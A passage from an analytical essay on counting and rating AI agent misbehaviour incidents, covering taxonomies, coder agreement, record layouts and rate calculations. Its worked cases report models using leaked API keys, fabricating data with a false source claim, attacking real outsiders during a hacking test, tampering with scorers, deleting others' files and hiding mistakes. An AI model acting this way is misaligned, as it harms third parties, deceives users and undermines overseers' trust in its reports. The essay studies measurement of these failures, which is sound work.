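The Observatory's table lists ten behaviours that researchers had previously seen in experiments, some of which include others. Shaffer Shane and colleagues define misalignment as a single action that goes against users' intentions or company policy. Strategic misalignment means taking several steps towards a misaligned objective, so it normally includes at least one misaligned action. If an agent takes five misaligned steps towards one such objective, an editor could record five misalignments, one strategic misalignment or all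 six. The robbery rule suggests recording only the strategic misalignment and treating the steps as parts of it.

Labels from different kinds of taxonomy are still useful together. A tracker could show, for instance, that most unauthorised changes happened because agents had too much access. But each kind of label needs its own column and total. Wang and colleagues likewise write, about classification in general, that errors, harms and risks "are not interchangeable".

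### How a longer list raises the count

A tracker's count of failures per incident can also rise just because its list of labels has become longer. In the first year of the invented tracker used earlier to show how a hierarchy hides trends, 50 incidents involved only destruction of data, 20 involved only deception, and 30 involved both. Suppose that agents behave exactly the same way the next year, but the editors replace "deception" with two labels, "fabricated data" and "false statement about the agent's own actions". Suppose also that both new labels apply to 25 of the 50 incidents with deception, including 10 of the 20 with only deception.

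| | Old list | New list |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 100 |
| Failures | 130 | 155 |
| Failures per incident | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| Compound incidents | 30 | 40 |

The number of failures rises by 19%, and the share of compound incidents from 30% to 40%. A reader who didn't know about the new labels could easily conclude that misbehaviour was becoming more complicated.

Researchers make choices like this whenever they write a taxonomy. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents. They split "no timely intervention" from "intervention or handoff failure" because users could have done different things in the two situations. They also merged cases where users couldn't tell what an agent could access into a wider category, "boundary violation". Other researchers could reasonably have chosen 10 or 15 categories.

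*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) divides 150 incidents into 23 failure modes, mostly engineering faults such as slow tools and incompatible data formats. Even with 23 options, each incident gets only one label, based on where in the system the failure began. The paper also describes three broader patterns, such as faults that go unnoticed because the system keeps producing plausible answers. An incident can fit several of these patterns, and 11% of the incidents fit at least two. The length of a list therefore matters less than whether editors can apply more than one label from it to an incident.

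Open lists are the hardest to compare over time. Pittaras and McGregor let annotators add new causes as they go, which makes sense for a young field. But an incident from the first year may have fewer labels than a similar one from the third year only because some labels didn't exist yet.

A tracker that changes its list should give the new list a version number and, as with any change in counting rules, relabel an earlier year's incidents with it. It can also keep the broad categories fixed. In the example above, the count of incidents with any deception would have stayed at 50.

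### How well coders agree

Even a fixed list doesn't help much if two people apply it differently. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two coders agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 incidents involved deception, and each answers "yes" for 10 of them. If they chose those 10 at random, they would agree on about 82 incidents, mostly by both answering "no". If they agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, so what looks like excellent agreement is only moderate after correcting for chance.

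Scores and grades need a weighted version, because a score of 6 is closer to 7 than to 2. Both the Observatory and MIT use quadratic weights, which penalise a disagreement by the square of the gap, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

The Observatory's agreement figures, 0.70 between two experts and 0.77 for Claude Opus 4.6, are weighted kappas from a test on 52 posts. To get the second figure, the researchers averaged the experts' scores, with a discussion whenever the two differed by more than two points. They then compared the scores from nine language models with these averages. Each model scored the posts three times, and Opus had the highest average kappa.

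The higher figure doesn't show that Opus is a better judge than the experts. The researchers compared Opus's scores with the average of two people's scores, which tends to be steadier than either person's alone. The sample also included both clear examples of scheming-related behaviour and posts that showed none, and a high kappa is easier to get when cases differ so much.

Of the Observatory's first 698 incidents, 668 scored 5 or 6, at or just above the threshold of 5 for counting an incident. A disagreement between 4 and 5 therefore decides whether a post enters the total, though it barely affects the weighted kappa.

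MIT's 2026 pilot was much smaller. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports on ten incidents and used no outside information. Each reviewer rated the severity of ten types of harm per incident, which gave 100 pairs of severity ratings. They gave the EU risk level only one rating per incident, which made ten pairs. For categories with no natural order, such as risk domains, MIT reported the percentage of exact matches. With ten incidents, changing one rating can move that percentage by ten points.

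The pilot's best result also needs testing on new incidents. MIT improved its instructions for the EU risk level by studying the models' mistakes on these ten incidents, then measured the improvement on the same ten. It plans to check future versions against incidents it has kept aside.

| Source | What the coders judged | Sample | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Scheming, from 0 to 9 | 52 posts | 0.70 |
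| MIT | Severity of ten types of harm | 10 incidents | 0.31 |
| MIT | Risk level under the EU's AI Act | 10 incidents | 0.56 |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether to include a case, and the reason for excluding it | 50 candidates | 0.85 |
| Paul and Nandy | Where and how each failure began and spread | 150 incidents | 0.84, after two rounds of reconciling differences |

These figures measure different things, so the table isn't a ranking. Wang and colleagues' coders had the simplest task, and Paul and Nandy's had discussed their disagreements before the final measurement. Kumar and colleagues report no kappa for the Agent Incident Registry. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so the researchers rightly decided that this wasn't an independent test.

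None of the five figures shows whether two people would divide a compound incident into the same failures. Two experts could both give a post a 6, one because of a deleted database and the other because of a lie about it. A tracker that counts failures should have two people independently label a sample using the same list of failures. It could then publish a kappa for each label and how often they found the same number of failures.

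### The earnings-data case

OpenAI's case of 15 May 2026 shows how these rules apply. The company disclosed it in September, in one of six reports on misbehaving models published with its new disclosure rules. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the model tried disposable email addresses and a leaked API key while looking for county earnings data, then invented nine values and said they came from a chart.

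A coder who relied on summaries could easily miss half of this. The description accompanying *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, 2026) mentions leaked keys, public uploads and bypassed network limits. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) covers the same six reports but highlights models "hiding mistakes and making up data". Both summaries are fair, but they would suggest different labels. Even the title of OpenAI's report on the case leaves out the invented values, though it mentions the disposable emails and the search for keys.

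The proposed record below is modelled on NIBRS police records, with one part for the incident as a whole and a separate part for each failure. No tracker is known to use this layout.

| Field for the incident | Entry |
|---|---|
| Boundary | One incident: the same model did everything while working on one task |
| Date and setting | 15 May 2026, in training at OpenAI |
| Agents | One internal model |
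| Evidence | OpenAI's own report; no independent source |
| Most serious failure | Use of the leaked key, if acts against outsiders rank first |

| Field for each failure | Use of a leaked key | Invented earnings data |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted or completed | Completed: the login worked | Completed: the model gave nine values |
| Order and causal link | Came first, in an effort to get the data | Came second, after that effort had failed; the link is likely but not proved |
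| Acts counted as part of it | Disposable emails, search for keys | False claim to have copied the values from a chart |
| Affected parties | The key's owner and the service that accepted it; no reported damage | Whoever was to use the answer |
| Confidence about the act | High | High |
| Confidence about the cause | Low | Low |

Several of these entries depend on judgement. The model completed the unauthorised access when it logged in with the key, though someone might call this an attempt because the model never got the data it was looking for. Similarly, the FBI defines burglary as unlawful entry with the intent to commit a theft or another serious crime, so a burglar who gets in and finds nothing to steal has still completed the burglary.

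An agent that tries several leaked keys and finds that none of them work has only attempted unauthorised access. Under NIBRS, police record most attempts under the same offence as the completed act and mark them as attempted. One exception is attempted murder, which they record as aggravated assault, and they always mark assaults as completed. False statements are similar to assaults, because an agent that gives a user invented data has completed the fabrication even if the user spots it immediately.

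The search for keys is part of the unauthorised access because it was preparation for that access. If the model had found a key and stopped, the search would need its own entry, perhaps as an attempt. Using the disposable emails may have broken some website's terms of use, but the published account doesn't establish that, so the record mentions the emails without counting them as a failure.

The claim about the chart made the invented values more convincing, but the model apparently made that claim in the same answer, to the same person and about the same figures. A stricter coder might count it separately because an agent can invent data without naming a source. If the emails and the search were also counted separately, the case would have five failures instead of two. The record lists all five acts, so anyone who prefers the longer count can still use it.

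NIBRS has a field that connects each victim to the offences they suffered, and the proposed record similarly connects each affected party to the failures that affected them. Without this, a reader might think the owner of the key had received false data. It is also unclear who was deceived, because the incident happened in training and the request may have been a practice task with nobody waiting for the answer.

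### Confidence about the act and its cause

Lemieux and Abouzeid give one rating for their confidence that an AI agent acted and another for their confidence in the explanation. In the earnings-data case, their confidence is high for the act and low for the explanation. These ratings apply to the whole case, so the proposed record repeats them for both failures. In their evidence table, 13 of the 16 rows have a high rating for the act, but only one row, on price collusion in economic experiments, has a high rating for the explanation.

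These ratings can change independently. In July 2026 Anthropic attributed its models' attacks on real systems mostly to faults in the test set-up, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing this. The explanation changed, but nobody doubted that the models had carried out the attacks. A tracker with a single confidence rating would have had to lower that rating for the whole record.

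For the earnings-data case, the most obvious explanation is that the model invented values because it couldn't find real ones and training rewarded it for giving an answer. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid's summary, OpenAI changed its grading in response to fabrications of this type. That fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because a company might sensibly change its grading without knowing exactly what went wrong.

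Recording doubt also lets readers see how much it affects the results. Kumar and colleagues flagged 113 records in which it was debatable whether the agent, a person or something else had acted. Of the 380 records in which they judged that the agent had acted, 33% involved actual harm. Reclassifying the debatable records to make that figure as low and as high as possible gave a range of 27% to 42%. A tracker that rates its confidence in each failure could publish a similar range for its count of fabrications.

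### Comparison with other records

The Agent Incident Registry records several things that the proposed layout leaves out, including the system's abilities and degree of independence, how the event started, any guardrails and whether the agent bypassed them, and what the company did afterwards. Each record needs a source that the researchers could open and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. These are good requirements, but a quotation for each failure would be better. Readers could then see immediately if a source supported the claim that the agent used the key but not the claim that it invented values.

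The registry's mechanism codes apply to the record as a whole, whereas the proposed layout gives each failure its own order, status and affected parties. The registry treats the first code in a record's list as the main one, but this isn't necessarily the most serious failure, because the order partly reflects how the researchers built up the list.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) focuses more on causes, which it groups into system factors (such as training and system prompts, the developer's standing instructions to the model), contextual factors (such as the task and available tools), and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding information or making a poor decision). One failure can have causes in all three groups. In the earnings-data case, possible causes include training that rewarded confident answers, a data source the model couldn't open,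 and a bad decision about what to do next.

To test explanations like these, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documents about the system, access to the system, and information about the agent's tools. A member of the public who reports an incident rarely has any of this. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what a report should contain from what companies should keep and give to investigators on request. The proposed record could do the same, with its "cause" field staying at "unknown" or "low" until someone had examined the logs.

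### The cost of filing

The proposed record needs 19 entries for the earnings-data case. Five describe the incident, and seven describe each of the two failures, including its name. A third failure would bring the total to 26. A tracker that keeps one label per incident needs only that label and a source. The longer form could discourage people from reporting, especially users who just want to post a screenshot.

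Many of the fields would also remain empty. Wang and colleagues wanted to record details such as whether an agent needed approval for its actions or kept running in the background, but incident reports rarely gave them consistently, so the team used two broad levels of autonomy instead. Kumar and colleagues left financial losses and the privileges of agents' tools out of their analysis for the same reason. If editors must fill in every field, some will guess, so "unknown" should always be an acceptable answer.

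Police reduce the burden partly by taking NIBRS data from records they already keep. AI developers could similarly use software to fill in part of the record from their logs, which may already contain the time of each action, the tools an agent used and the number of agents. This wouldn't help with cases that outsiders discover, and someone would still need to decide which actions were failures.

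NIBRS also asks for less detail about lesser crimes. Police file full incident reports for the 52 offences in its main group, and only arrest reports for ten others, such as drunkenness and trespassing. The designers considered how serious and common each crime was, and how much work the data would take to collect, when they chose the main group. A tracker could use a short form for most incidents and a full one for compound or serious cases.

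The short form should ask for the date, the product, what the agent did, and a link or screenshot. Editors, perhaps with help from a language model, could then list the failures and mark each as attempted or completed. They should list each failure from the start, even when they know little about it, but can leave the order, causal links and confidence about causes until someone has better evidence.

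## Calculating rates from incidents with several failures

A tracker that lists every failure in each incident has the data for both a hierarchy count and a full count. If its editors also know how many runs or conversations the agents had, they can turn those counts into rates. In one evaluation from July 2026, the same records make one model look either nine times worse than another or slightly better, depending on the unit counted.

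### The basic quantities

Let *N* be the number of incidents in a tracker and *F* the number of failures, counting each kind of failure once per incident. The mean number of failures per incident is

*m* = *F* / *N*

Each type of failure also has a full count, *A* (the incidents in which it occurred), and a hierarchy count, *H* (the incidents in which it was the most serious failure). The share of its occurrences that a hierarchy suppresses is

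*S* = (*A* − *H*) / *A*

Suppose a tracker has 100 incidents and ranks unauthorised access first, destruction of data second and deception third. Agents deceived someone in 60 of the incidents, and in 45 of those they also did something that ranks higher.

| Failure | Full count (*A*) | Hierarchy count (*H*) | Share suppressed (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 40 | 40 | 0% |
| Destruction of data | 50 | 45 | 10% |
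| Deception | 60 | 15 | 75% |
| Total | 150 | 100 | 33% |

The hierarchy count leaves out three quarters of the deception failures. Deception is the most common failure in the full count but the rarest in the hierarchy count.

Counting every failure gives a total of *F*. A hierarchy counts only the worst failure in each incident, so its total is *N*, the number of incidents. It therefore drops *F* − *N* failures, which is a share of 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is the mean number of failures per incident. At a mean of 1.2 it drops 17% of failures, and at a mean of 2 it drops half. The mean doesn't show which types lose the most, since that depends on the ranking.

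Readers can't calculate full counts from hierarchy counts, but they can set limits on them. If a failure occurred in an incident but wasn't the worst one, the incident was counted under a type ranked above it. The full count for any type therefore lies between its own hierarchy count and that count plus the hierarchy counts of every type above it. In the example, destruction of data occurred in 45 to 85 incidents, and deception in 15 to 100. The hierarchy count is exact for the top-ranked type, but it gives only a minimum for the lowest-ranked type, which could have occurred in every incident.

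### The AISI evaluation

Of the sources Lemieux and Abouzeid collected, only the report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a denominator. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute tested seven models in 122 runs on two simulated computer networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet.

These numbers give three rates:

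- **Share of runs affected:** 10 / 122 = 8.2%
- **Actions per run:** 19 / 122 = 0.16
- **Actions per affected run:** 19 / 10 = 1.9

Multiplying the first rate by the third gives the second. If actions per run fell in a later test, agents may have misbehaved in fewer runs, or taken fewer such actions in each run where they misbehaved.

If AISI had kept only the most serious action in each affected run, it would have dropped 9 of the 19 actions, or 47%. This equals 1 − 1/1.9, where 1.9 is the average number of actions per affected run. The 19 are actions, not failures, so the number of failures would be lower if an agent did the same kind of thing twice in one run.

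The figure of 19 also depends on how the investigators grouped the acts. In the most serious run, according to AISI's technical report as quoted by Willison (2026), the agent created a GitHub account, submitted malicious code, and created a second account to pose as another person endorsing it. It also sent targeted emails with malicious content and planned an attack on other coding agents. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that a separate run produced 145 code repositories and 33 software releases. Counting each of those as an action would give that run alone 178 actions, more than nine times AISI's total for the whole evaluation, but the share of runs affected would still be 8.2%.

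The mean of 1.9 actions may not describe a typical affected run well. Both actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came from one run, which leaves nine affected runs and 17 actions for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. One of those nine runs could have had nine actions and the other eight one each, or eight could have had two each and the ninth only one. Counting Sol's run, two to nine of the 10 affected runs may therefore have involved more than one action. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one agent's sustained activity, which suggests a number near the bottom of that range.

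A count of incidents would be lower still. AISI states that the cases "were not separate incidents" and describes them as a few connected behaviours. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so even the 10 runs aren't clearly 10 separate incidents. The AI Incident Database put all the cases in one record, *Incident 1633*, with four reports attached. A reader could correctly give the size of the episode as 19, 10 or 1.

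### Comparing the two models

AISI ran Mythos 5 more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the raw counts exaggerate the difference between them.

| Measure | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mythos 5 relative to Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 8.5 times |
| Affected runs | 9 | 1 | 9 times |
| Share of runs affected | 20.9% | 2.9% | 7.3 times |
| Actions per run | 0.40 | 0.06 | 6.9 times |
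| Actions per affected run | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 times |

Mythos 5 did much worse by every measure except the last, where Sol looks slightly worse based on one run. The share of runs affected is the best measure for comparing how often the models misbehaved, because it accounts for the different numbers of runs and doesn't change if someone divides the actions differently. It doesn't measure how far each agent went, so a severity grade should accompany it.

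The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 combined runs, but this doesn't prove they were safe. An agent with a 6% chance of misbehaving in each run would complete 44 independent runs without misbehaving about 7% of the time.

The overall figure of 8.2% also depends on how AISI divided the runs among the models. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, and it had misbehaved at the same rate as in its actual runs, about 26 runs would have been affected instead of 10. Someone comparing these results with a later evaluation would therefore need to compare each model separately.

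### The conditions of the test

None of these rates describes ordinary use, because AISI tested the models in a configuration that customers can't buy. It wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models, so it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block misuse.

The task may also have encouraged misbehaviour. It was a difficult hacking challenge, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents not to attack outsiders over the internet or manipulate people. AISI doesn't think the faulty prompts fully explain what happened, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed. But it says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

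Some runs may have had less time to go wrong than others. AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour of the security alert on 28 July, which may have cut some of them short. The timeline Willison reproduces for the most serious run covers 34.5 hours. An agent stopped after two hours would have had far less time, and a rate per hour of activity would account for this difference.

The July figures are not an upper limit either, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.9% is a poor guide to later models. In September 2026, AISI reported that the newer GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install, as the agent tried to do in July.

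### Why percentages for different failures can't be added

Suppose a developer reports that its agents bypassed a restriction in 0.9% of runs, fabricated data in 0.6% and hid a mistake in 0.3%. The sum of these rates, 1.8%, is the share of runs with any of these failures only if no run involved more than one of them.

In 10,000 runs, the percentages correspond to 90, 60 and 30 runs. If every run with fabricated data or a hidden mistake was also one of the 90 with a bypass, only 90 runs were affected, or 0.9%. If the three groups don't overlap at all, 180 runs were affected, or 1.8%. Without more information, a reader can say only that the true figure lies between these limits. In general,

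largest single rate ≤ share of runs with any failure ≤ sum of the rates

with the upper limit capped at 100%.

Assuming that the behaviours are independent gives 1 − (0.991 × 0.994 × 0.997), or 1.79%, which is almost the same as adding the rates, because rare events seldom coincide by chance. But an agent's failures often coincide because one leads to another, so the true share is likely to be well below 1.79%.

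The share of runs with at least one of two behaviours is exactly the sum of their rates minus the share with both. METR publishes the overlap for its list, in which 25 of 44 incidents involved both overreach and deception. If every incident involved at least one of them, the separate counts for overreach and deception add up to 69, and a reader who saw only those counts could think there were 69 incidents. The mean would then be 1.57 failures per incident, counting each behaviour at most once per incident.

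### The limits applied to published rates

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a website that collects public complaints about AI agents. It lists 3,607 incidents, all unverified user reports. A language model labelled them, and one incident can have several labels, so the percentages overlap. The 13 label counts on the page add up to 4,902, or 136% of the number of incidents.

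The limits show how many incidents could involve any of a group of related labels:

| Group of labels | Separate counts | Incidents with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, metric spoofing, test tampering | 217, 87, 45 | 217 to 349 (6.0% to 9.7%) |
| Destructive actions, unauthorised access, credential misuse | 622, 237, 49 | 622 to 908 (17.2% to 25.2%) |
| Overeagerness, other misalignment | 1,566, 1,555 | 1,566 to 3,121 (43.4% to 86.5%) |

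For the first group, the true number depends on how the model labelled test tampering, which is usually a form of reward hacking. The number is near 217 if the model gave such cases both labels, and nearer 349 if it gave them only the narrower one.

The last range is narrower if every incident has at least one label. The other 11 labels add up to 1,781, so they cover at most 1,781 of the 3,607 incidents. At least 1,826 incidents must then involve overeagerness or other misalignment, which raises the lower limit from 43.4% to 50.6%.

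The same totals set an upper limit on the share of compound incidents. Assigning one label to each incident leaves 1,295 labels. If each of these belongs to a different incident, 1,295 incidents (36%) have two labels. If they are concentrated in as few incidents as the separate label counts allow, 184 incidents (5%) have more than one label. Some of the extra labels may describe the same act twice, so even 36% could overstate how many incidents involved several failures.

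Each incident on the website also has a single severity grade, so readers can add the counts for different grades without counting any incident twice. The website lists 618 incidents as significant and 121 as severe, so 739, or 20.5%, were at least significant.

Press coverage of OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents includes a total but no comparable breakdown. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories (records of what an agent did during a task) over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, and no real conversation reached the highest level, which is meant for cases such as coherent scheming.

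If a conversation and a trajectory are the same unit, and there were at least 10 million of them, no more than about 0.01% had moderate alerts. The rate of alerts for genuine misbehaviour is lower, because many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. Neither rate includes anything the monitor missed or rated as less serious.

If about 1,000 conversations had at least one moderate alert, no single behaviour can have triggered one in more than about 1,000 conversations. But the total doesn't show whether 900 of them involved deception or only 10. If OpenAI published a rate for each behaviour, readers would still need the overall total, because they couldn't calculate it by adding those rates.

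Choosing conversations as the unit can also affect what counts as a failure. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses AI models to look for problems in ChatGPT conversations. The models score each problem's severity, so one conversation can have several scores. In one case, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same kind of question instead of getting on with the task. Each question was harmless alone, but the repetition was a problem. A rate per message would have to count this as eight failures or none, while a rate per conversation counts it once.

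### Gray Swan's tracker

The security company Gray Swan avoids double-counting runs with several failures by directly measuring the share of runs with at least one failure. For its reward-hacking test, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the "share of runs in which the agent cheated", averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, this share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

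*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) groups three kinds of cheating under one label: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. An agent that did all three in one run would add only one run to the total. This avoids having to estimate how often the three overlap, but the headline figure can't show whether a model mostly tampers with the scorer or mostly crosses boundaries.

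One of the test's examples could involve two failures. An agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. If the agent was supposed to file one, a full count would include both the deletion and the missing report, but the run would count only once in Gray Swan's figure.

Averaging over scenarios hides whether failures are concentrated in a few of them. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, and so does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first has a specific weakness that its developer might be able to fix, while the second is slightly unreliable in all of them.

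Press coverage can change the unit without anyone noticing. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system "in just 0.8% of scenarios". There are 25 scenarios, and 0.8% of them would be a fifth of one scenario, so the figure makes sense only as a share of runs.

Comparing Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% with the 8.2% from AISI's evaluation would also be a mistake. Both are shares of runs, but Gray Swan counts cheating on ordinary tasks, some of it probably trivial, while AISI counted actions against real outsiders during a hacking test.

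Two rates calculated from the same data can differ widely. In Gray Swan's public competitions, participants try to make AI models break their rules. In one set of results, 157,308 of 5.7 million attempts succeeded (2.8%), but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once (26%). The first rate is the chance that a given attempt works, and the second is the chance that a given participant eventually succeeds.

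### A rise in failures with no rise in incidents

A tracker whose headline figure is total failures can show a sharp rise when the number of incidents hasn't changed. Suppose it records 100 incidents in each of two years, the mean number of failures per incident rises from 1.2 to 2.0, and people use agents twice as much in the second year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 100 | None |
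| Failures per incident | 1.2 | 2.0 | Up 67% |
| Failures | 120 | 200 | Up 67% |
| Runs | 10,000 | 20,000 | Up 100% |
| Incidents per 1,000 runs | 10 | 5 | Down 50% |
| Failures per 1,000 runs | 12 | 10 | Down 17% |

A run in the second year was half as likely to go wrong, but the headline "AI failures up 67%" would still be accurate. Most readers would take it to mean that agents had become less reliable.

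The mean number of failures per incident may have risen because agents now do more damage once something goes wrong, or lie about it more often, and either would be worrying. But the mean would also rise if editors added labels to their list, got access to better logs, or started counting later concealment as part of the original incident. Labelling both years' incidents with the same list would rule out the added labels as a cause.

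Total failures (*F*) equal the number of incidents (*N*) times the mean number of failures per incident (*m*), so a tracker can always separate a trend in failures into changes in *N* and *m*. If incidents fell from 100 to 70 while the mean rose from 1.2 to 2.0, failures would rise from 120 to 140. A tracker that published only the 17% rise in failures would hide the 30% fall in incidents.

### Failures that depend on each other

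Margins of error are normally calculated on the assumption that observations are independent, meaning that one result doesn't make another more likely. Failures within the same incident aren't independent. If an agent deletes a database and then lies about it, the lie happened partly because of the deletion. Two hundred failures from 100 incidents therefore contain less information than 200 failures from 200 separate incidents.

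Statisticians estimate the loss with a quantity called the design effect. For groups of equal size it is

design effect = 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*

where *k* is the number of observations in each group and *ρ* is how strongly observations in the same group resemble each other, from 0 (no more than any others) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

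Suppose a tracker has 100 incidents with two failures each, and half of the 200 failures harmed someone outside the task. If the failures are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. If the correlation between failures in the same incident (*ρ*) is 0.5, the design effect is 1.5, the effective sample is 133 and the margin grows to 8.5 points. If the two failures in an incident always have the same result, the effective sample is 100 and the margin is nearly 10 points.

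The loss is much greater for swarms. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Even if *ρ* were only 0.1, the design effect would be about 71, and the 700 agents would provide roughly as much information as 10 independent ones.

Agents have strongly influenced each other in experiments. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Treating such a network as 256 independent tests of a model would make the result look far more precise than it is.

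Splitting the data by task doesn't necessarily restore independence either, because agents with a shared history can behave alike even on different tasks. Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty shared record. Of the agents that had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

In the AISI evaluation, the choice of unit changes how strong the evidence against Mythos 5 appears. Suppose that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to misbehave in any run. If the 19 actions were independent, the chance of Sol having two or fewer of them would be 0.16%. If we count the 10 affected runs instead, the chance of Sol having one or none is 1.7%, about 11 times higher. The difference between the models is probably still real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than a comparison of 17 actions with 2 suggests.

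Even the calculation based on runs understates the uncertainty, because some agents reused accounts left by others, so the runs were not independent. The same applies to the overall rate of 8.2%. Its 95% confidence interval would be about 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs were independent, but the true uncertainty is larger.

Repeated tests have a similar problem. According to Faisal, Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. Five attempts at the same task share its wording and its opportunities for cheating, so they are less informative than attempts at five different tasks.

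Editors can get more realistic margins of error by resampling whole incidents. Software draws incidents at random from the tracker, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original, and keeps all the failures in each one. It recalculates the rate, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the margin. If several runs are linked, as AISI's were, the software should draw them as one group. The method works badly when a tracker has only a few groups, so in that case editors should report the counts and describe the links.

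### Figures to publish together

A tracker should publish the following figures side by side, with the same dates and the same counting rules:

| Figure | What it lets readers do |
|---|---|
| Number of runs or conversations, or "unknown" | Turn counts into rates, or see that they can't |
| Number of runs with at least one failure | Compare models without depending on how editors divided up the acts |
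| Number of incidents and of failures | Separate a rise in incidents from a rise in failures per incident |
| Number of incidents with two or more failures | See whether a few complicated cases account for a high mean |
| Full count and hierarchy count for each failure, with the ranking | See how much a hierarchy hides |
| Number of incidents with each pair of failures | Avoid counting an incident twice when combining categories |
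| Margin of error, with incidents or linked groups as the unit | Judge whether a difference could be due to chance |

Test results also need a description of the conditions, including internet access, safety filters and any faults in the set-up. This description belongs next to the rate, because people often quote a percentage without the report it came from.

Recording failures at two levels needn't take much extra work. In a separate study of cheating, AISI used a language model as a monitor to label both whole trajectories and individual actions, so one pass could supply both counts. AISI also tested the monitor on known examples of cheating to estimate how many the monitor missed, and presented its results as lower limits.

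For a small tracker, the simplest solution is a public file with one row for each failure and an identifier for the incident it belongs to. Readers could use it to calculate every count in the table except the total number of runs, although they could count affected runs only if each row also identified the run. They could also merge labels they consider equivalent.

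## Estimating the incidents that nobody records

A public file of failures lets readers calculate many rates, but only from incidents that somebody noticed and reported. Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for crimes that happen but never enter the record. Albert Biderman and Albert Reiss examined the problem in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime* (1967), after working on some of the first victim surveys for a US presidential commission. They didn't think surveys would reveal the true amount of crime. Every method finds some crimes more easily than others, so they wanted to know what kinds of crime a new method would uncover, as well as how many crimes.

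To measure the dark figure, researchers who run victim surveys also ask whether the police found out about each crime. If the answers imply that a town had 1,000 burglaries and that the police heard about 450 of them, the reporting rate is 45% and at least 550 burglaries are missing from police records. More may be missing, because police don't record everything they hear about.

In the 2022 US survey, the police knew of roughly 42% of violent crimes and 32% of property crimes. The rate was about 80% for vehicle theft, where owners usually need a police report to claim insurance, and about 64% for robbery, but only about a quarter for ordinary theft and a fifth for rape and sexual assault. If a city had equal numbers of car thefts and rapes, its police would hear about roughly four times as many car thefts.

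Surveys also miss some crimes, because murder victims can't be interviewed and people can't report a fraud they haven't noticed. The second problem matters more for AI, because a user who believes an agent's invented figures doesn't know that anything went wrong.

A survey also needs a rule for incidents that involve several crimes. The US survey uses a hierarchy, so it classifies someone who was robbed and raped as a victim of rape and leaves the robbery out of the published robbery rate. Interviewers still ask about weapons, injuries and stolen property, so researchers can find the robbery in the detailed data.

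Anyone estimating the dark figure, the number of incidents that go unrecorded, has to use the same counting rule for the recorded incidents and the estimated total. Suppose a tracker lists every failure in each incident and has 60 incidents with deception. A survey of the same agents finds 200 incidents with deception, but classifies only 80 of them as deception because something worse happened in the others. Dividing 60 by 80 suggests that the tracker catches 75% of incidents with deception, but it catches 60 of 200, or 30%.

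### Where AI incidents drop out

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes six stages an incident must pass through to enter a public database. The table applies them to an invented case in which an agent deletes a folder and then tells the user the folder never existed.

| Stage | What has to happen | How this incident could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is noticeable | The user never looks for the folder |
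| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | The user believes the agent |
| Recording | Someone or something makes a record, and it survives | The user closes the session without saving it |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The user's employer forbids sharing screenshots |
| Capture | A tracker picks up the report | The user posts on a forum that no tracker searches |
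| Scope | The report fits the tracker's definition | The tracker covers only harm to the public |

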